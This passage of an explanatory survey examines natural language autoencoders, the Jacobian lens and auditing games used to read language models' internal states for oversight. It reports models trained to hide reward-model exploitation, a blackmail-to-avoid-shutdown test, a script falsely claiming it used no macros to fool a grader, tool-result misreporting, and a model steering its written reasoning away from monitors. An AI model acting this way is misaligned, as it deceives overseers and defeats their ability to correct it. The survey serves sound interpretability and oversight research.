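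A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense at first, because it was not trained on input with a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. One text about a political purge in Korea stopped at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The researchers trained the verbalizer to write such summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

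Reinforcement learning comes next. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar ones. Training also adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's style drifts from its warm start.

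The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − ĥ‖² / E‖*h* − h̄‖²

Here *h* is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E means an average over many texts. Always returning the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the originals, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

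This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their scores kept rising. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty, so a good reconstruction score alone is not a reason to believe a description.

### Checks on the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. They built five tests around facts that an activation should contain, and ran them on three Claude models. Scores rose during reinforcement learning, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent, so it had most of that ability before reinforcement learning began. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can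 be used to compare verbalizers, but they cannot show that a verbalizer finds anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

Another check tested whether the descriptions contained a private code. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could learn to hide information in the order of the snippets or in odd word choices, much as agents in signalling games invent codes. Rewriting a description would destroy such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but compression also removes ordinary information.

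The researchers also used edited descriptions to change what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the verbalizer's description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the model's activation:

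*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

An edit that contains "mouse" might push the model towards that word whether or not the model had a plan. A further experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description of the prompt and added the resulting direction at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers as the right answer. However,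 the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a weaker interpretation, in which the direction carries the content of the edit and the model may therefore respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs.

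### False statements about the input

The descriptions often contain errors that anyone can check against the text. In the rhyme experiment, the verbalizer quoted lines that were not in the prompt, including one about wearing a white jacket. To study such errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims each description made about a text and judge whether the text supported them. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

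The verbalizer's general claims were more often true than its specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, its description correctly identified the topic but wrongly stated that the passage cited a particular chronicle. Claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a general audience, says that the company's researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and look for confirmation by other methods.

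The reconstructor is only weakly useful for spotting the errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the input text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against that text, and nobody knows whether such claims are false more or less often than claims about the input.

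### What the reconstruction score rewards

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the reconstruction criterion itself. A good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but the description may not explain what the activation does. A passport number likewise identifies a traveller even if the passport lists the wrong profession.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims in a description contribute to reconstructing activations, using a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Reconstructions from the verbalizer's descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and rebuilt the activations. Only 2.1 per cent of the replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction, at a middling threshold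 for what counts as a change. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstructions, so the reconstructions depended mostly on the general topic.

The test probably misses some claims that matter, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But even if the true rate were four times the measured rate, more than nine in ten specific claims would make no difference. Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general topic. The verbalizer therefore often stated details that its activation hardly contained, and the score did not penalize them.

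Private codes did appear in an artificial setting. Dingeto trained small verbalizers and reconstructors on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false statements. For example, the verbalizer might always write "lamp" when the object was a mirror, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "lamp" into the activation for a mirror. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, most of the false statements no longer helped it reconstruct the activations, but the true ones still helped. An engineer can run this check on any verbalizer by training a second reconstructor.

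Comparing whole descriptions gives a similar result. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats the method as a signalling game in which training never requires the sender to rule anything out. The paper compared descriptions using the reconstructor from one released pair, and the better description was the one whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In a test with 35 cases, it beat versions with one claim changed to something false only 60.2 per cent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with guessing.

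A human overseer would face a harder task, because they cannot make such comparisons with the true activation. Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbalizer's own description was true. This assumption is doubtful given the verbalizer's record of false claims, although the two versions differed in only one claim. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, so private codes do not explain the result for this pair.

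Training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities. Applying the same reward from the start made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The reward also depends on another model checking claims against the text, so it cannot directly train the verbalizer to describe the model's plans accurately.

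Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead, by training it with extra linear classifiers that keep chosen facts readable in its activations. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a separate probe could then tell the verbalizer's true claims about those facts from its false ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Without the extra training, the score was 0.82. The developer has to choose the facts in advance, so the method loses some of the freedom that made free-text descriptions attractive.

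### The words a model is ready to say

A different method avoids training a verbalizer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) examines which parts of an activation a model can put into words itself. Its tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for how directions change from layer to layer.

Suppose an engineer nudges an activation slightly in a middle layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activation at this token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these small changes. It depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

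*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ]

To read an activation from layer ℓ, the method multiplies it by *J*_ℓ, rescales the result and applies the matrix that the model normally uses to score words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to say, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. The method also gives each token a direction in the layer. The J-space consists of the activations made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

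The lens is built from the effects of activations on words, so it can be expected to predict what a model will say. More interestingly, the same directions take part in reasoning the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens along the way. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6".

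Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If swapping the animals had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They obtained a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one experiment, the model thought of an item such as a sport and then named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about spiders. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the new answer. A swap counted as a success if the new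 answer was among the model's top five words in the naming task, or was its top word in the reasoning task.

| Part of the concept swapped | Naming an item | Reasoning with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the concepts' variance in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning task. The much larger remainder had little effect on the answer, and most of that effect passed through the J-space.

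### States that do not reach the words

Much of a model's computation happens outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variance in an activation. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

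Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens and altering number representations there had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model used the line length in both cases but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

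Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token had almost no effect on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. On questions with an unspoken middle step, removing them across enough layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning tends to use the J-space and automatic processing does not, but they cannot predict which of the two a new task will involve. They warn that a harmful habit might also run without appearing in the lens if training has reinforced it enough. A driving model could also brake for pedestrians, or fail to, through a similar automatic process.

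A state that the lens does not show may still be possible to put into words. The lens shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a document) appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring whole phrases against an activation. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could report.

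A verbalizer receives the whole activation, so it could in principle describe states outside the J-space. But it begins as a copy of the target model and may share its blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to state its hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations.

### A plausible story from a few clues

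A verbalizer may also add information that its activation does not contain. Suppose an activation from a driving model represents only a car, a school and sudden braking. A capable language model could easily write that a child had run into the road. Even if that were true, the verbalizer would have inferred it from the other details, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the driving model had recognised a child.

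Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this can happen and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. They reply that a verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole conversation, and no leading question, so it has less material for making up a story. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before any appeared in the reply, and the researchers later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour. Because nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian, its descriptions were stronger evidence than a guess from an oracle that had been asked.

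Researchers can test whether an activation adds information beyond the text by comparing the verbalizer with a model that reads only the text. Bazzani and Mossing, who also worked on the original method, did this with Qwen3-8B. They asked it to identify a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly.

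However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not need the activations for questions like these. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Overseers often need to answer causal questions like this, and a description of one activation may contain little information about them.

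### The translator that says what people believe

Before these tools existed, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, raised a more general worry in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report the information it holds. The report's main example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this well it tracks what happens in the room. The owners train a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?"

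They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter fit those cases. A direct translator reports what the system's internal state represents. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
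| Obvious theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Thief leaves a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the last case, where the owners do not know the right answer and so cannot supply it for training. If they label such a case by watching the camera, the label will be wrong and training will favour the human simulator. Training may also favour the simulator if predicting human beliefs is easier than translating an unfamiliar internal state. As with a reasoning shortcut, the available answers fit the wrong reporter as well as the right one.

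This problem applies directly to activation oracles, since they learn from answers that somebody could supply. The main training of a natural language autoencoder has the advantage of using no such answers. If the target's activation encodes the theft, a description that omits it should give a slightly worse reconstruction, so a verbalizer that reported only what the camera showed would lose some of its reward.

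If the theft accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the activations, describing it perfectly can raise the FVE by at most 0.01. The description has room for only a few hundred words, so the theft may be left out. Yet the J-space experiments show that a small part of an activation can determine what a model says. Bazzani and Mossing found a possible case of this kind of omission. After the first 100 training steps, their verbalizers became less likely to mention the method a model was using to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start is another reason for concern, because it trains the verbalizer on summaries by a model that has read only the text, and these are close to what a human simulator would say.

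Testing for a human simulator is difficult because it requires knowing what the activation really represents. Denamganaï points out that anyone who labels descriptions of activations as true or false must either solve this problem or assume an answer to it. The experiment with rival descriptions therefore used only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and left out claims about a model's intentions.

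Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training a model to keep a secret they already know. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen trained to keep a particular word secret, and checked whether a judge could guess the word from the verbalizer's descriptions. For six of the words, the original verbalizer's descriptions of an earlier layer revealed the secret more reliably than its descriptions of the layer it was trained on. An overseer who read only the descriptions of the training layer could therefore miss a secret that the same verbalizer could describe from another layer.

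## Giving the readings to an overseer

An overseer reads a model's internal states to decide something, such as whether to release the model, which training data to fix, or whether to believe an answer. A reading can look sensible without improving that decision. To test whether the readings help, researchers can give two groups of overseers the same task, show the readings to only one group, and compare how often each group is right.

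### Human auditors and AI auditors

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask people who do not know about it to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly exploiting the system that scored its answers. In the other, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

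Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, or how often a wrong reading misled the people who trusted it. Koh and colleagues did not measure this either, because they simulated the radiologist who corrected the knee model. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that already knows the flaw cannot search for it again. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out an investigation. Experiments with agents can show whether readings contain usable evidence, but people may rely on a fluent sentence more or less than an agent does.

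### A model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used agents to test natural language autoencoders, whose verbalizers describe activations in English. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 similar to the model in Marks's game. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford University study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending doctors. The developers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

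The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it discovered the root cause, which was that the target knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a verbalizer won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbalizer on the reply, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

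This is a real improvement, although agents with a verbalizer still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The verbalizer mainly helped them connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The result also depended on choices that an auditor might get wrong. The verbalizer that proved useful read a layer just before the middle of the network, while verbalizers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favours the kind of evidence a verbalizer provides. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the verbalizer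 didn't help them further.

### More flaws, and flaws nobody planted

AuditBench covers many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs.

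The best tools did not use the model's internals. The most successful method used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. The researchers also tested five tools that use activations, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, but they did not test natural language autoencoders. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how the researchers had trained it not to confess.

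| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples of not confessing | less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

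Internal tools can make an auditor worse because the auditor trusts them too much. One tool steered the target model towards honesty, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditing agents followed these false leads, and their overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. By contrast, features about AI governance helped agents notice a target's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two of the methods that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

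All these flaws were planted, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 explanations of a function for generating random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

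The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Claude always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools didn't improve the predictions of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

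The readings changed Opus's answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading or incomplete ones cancelled out the gains. The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The verbalizer's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because a secret word or an invented study appears in the readings but not in the conversation, so an auditor can look for the item that doesn't belong. When the names "max" and "min" cause an error, they are already in the prompt, so seeing them in a reading is no surprise. The experiment did not let Opus change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against relying on readings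 alone, but it doesn't show how much interventions would help.

### Three cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In the first case, early versions of the model had switched to Russian without being asked. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had come to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word does not seem to have been the cue.

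Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared five conversations that switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence for the explanation, although retraining the model without those examples would have tested it more directly.

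In the second case, a user gave Claude a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, even though it had been instructed to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

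The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where Claude wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. An overseer who read only that token's description might have concluded the opposite. An attribution graph supported the account of the calculation. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem and influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's "ends in 92".

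The third case concerned whether Claude recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so an overseer would want to know about suspicions the model doesn't express. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each conversation, excluding tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded each description. If at least one of the 50 indicated awareness of a test, the researchers counted the conversation as showing awareness.

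The grader had to distinguish descriptions such as "this is a safety evaluation context" from those that only noted the style of an exam question. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them. This shows that the grader interpreted the descriptions much as people did, but not that Claude suspected a test.

Even 97 per cent could be too low, because a single flagged description is enough to flag a conversation. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of descriptions at random, it would flag about 78 per cent of ordinary conversations. In practice it flagged 2 of 50 conversations from everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so its false alarms must be much rarer than that. Both conversations were about designing tests. With only 50 conversations, the true rate of flagged conversations could plausibly be as high as 14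 per cent.

The measure flagged 16 per cent of conversations in a test for destructive coding and 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

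In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the measure showed less awareness of being tested than Claude had expressed in writing. It sampled only fifty tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly Claude suspects it is being tested.

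A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical for an auditor to check every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for the best tokens to read when searching for hidden instructions or concealment. On three of four datasets, describing 5 per cent of the tokens found the threat almost as often as describing all of them. The structure of the chat was usually a better guide to where to look than signals from the model's own computation.

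Another way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made it easier to detect when a model was inventing a result, because the evidence ran through the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

### What the readings have decided

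The published accounts of release audits treat internal readings as leads and supporting evidence. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a script that used macros after the user had forbidden them, and that included a line saying it used none. The verbalizer's output described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used the method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned.

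Karvonen and colleagues observe that the reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on questions that no other method can settle, and mostly hedge about how far to trust the answers. This caution is sensible, but it means a reading carries the least weight when an overseer has no other evidence.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was confident in releasing the model in September 2026 because, in tests, it respected security and safety restrictions more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors what Astra writes and does when it uses tools. The company lists activation monitoring only among the alternatives it is investigating.

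### Written reasoning and internal states

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This text is part of the model's output, not an internal reading. The model reads it back, so it can help the model reach an answer, but it can also leave out or misdescribe the calculations that produced it. An activation is part of those calculations, though an overseer needs a tool to interpret it, and the tool can make mistakes.

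In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to monitor written reasoning new and fragile. Astra's results support the claim that it is fragile. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra often wrote less, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. In some tests about health, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion.

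Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI gave it problems with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, the researchers asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about something else. Astra gave the right name, but its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and contained no trace of how it retrieved the name.

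That question only required the model to remember a fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need written reasoning may remain easier to monitor. However, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In one set of sabotage tasks, a specialised monitor that also had access to Astra's actions detected nearly every attempt.

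OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Such methods could help detect when a model is aware of being tested. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra's figure could be too low because it tends to write down less of what influences it, and a measure based on activations might detect awareness that the text omits.

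### How a sound reading goes stale

A reading that was accurate in testing can become inaccurate when the inputs change, as with the "living room" feature that ignored French. Verbalizers carry a similar risk, because about 95 per cent of the text used to train the Claude verbalizers resembled general training text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. An auditor who uses one on a long session of software work is relying on it to generalise beyond the text it was trained on.

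Further training can change the model being read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers seemed to work well on related versions of a model, but did not study this carefully. A verbalizer would probably keep writing fluent English even if it no longer matched its target, so an overseer could not detect the mismatch from the prose. The overseer should repeat the tests with known answers after each round of training.

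The tests may also need replacing as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing's question about an essay writer's native language tests for hidden knowledge only if the model cannot reliably answer it from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 can, so the test would not work on it.

The most serious risk comes from rewarding a model for how its readings look. If developers reduce a driving model's reward whenever a verbalizer mentions speeding, training could make the model drive more slowly, or it could instead change the model's activations so that the verbalizer no longer mentions speeding. The reading would improve in both cases, and the overseer could no longer use it to tell which had happened.

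AuditBench contains a version of this experiment with self-reports in place of activations. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models confessed far less often but still showed the hidden behaviours. Internal tools were also less useful on the models penalised for confessing. The penalty may have changed what their activations contained, but the agents may instead have used the tools badly.

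Avoiding such rewards may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. The company does not know why. An overseer therefore has to keep measuring whether a reading still works, even if nobody has trained the model to defeat it.

### Judging a claim of inspectability

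The case of 491 and 492 illustrates how to judge a claim that an overseer can read a model's internal state. The first step is to state the claim narrowly enough that evidence could refute it. For example, the claim could be that, in this conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out 491 while reading the problem and then relied on that result instead of the tool's. "The verbalizer shows why Claude ignores its tools" is too vague.

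An overseer should list the rival explanations before looking at more readings. Claude might have planned to hide the tool's result, misread 492, or redone the sum when it wrote the answer.

The value of a reading also depends on what an overseer would have concluded without it. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three others from the same paper. The verbalizer therefore added little by suggesting the cause. It may still help to decide between the rival explanations, because the conversation does not show when Claude first arrived at 491.

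The next step is to check whether the reading tracks what it is supposed to. If the researchers changed the numbers in the problem, the descriptions should contain the new answer before the tool returns anything. Statements that recur at several tokens deserve more trust than those that appear only once. A good reconstruction score should count for little, since Dingeto found that replacing true or false details with other false ones rarely changed the score.

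The overseer also has to check whether Claude used the early answer. The attribution graph supports the claim that it did, but gives only an estimate. For a stronger test, the overseer could suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether Claude reported 492. An easier test would be to make the tool return wrong answers to sums too hard for Claude to do without writing anything down. If the explanation is right, Claude should accept these wrong answers much more often.

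Finally, record the model version and the kinds of input that the evidence covers, and repeat the checks when either changes.

The early calculation is well supported for this one conversation, because the descriptions and the attribution graph agree. The conclusion that Claude did not plan to deceive the user is weaker, because it depends on finding no mention of deception in the earlier descriptions, and a verbalizer can leave things out. A developer could reasonably use this case to improve how Claude handles surprising tool results, but it would be poor evidence that Claude does not deceive its users.
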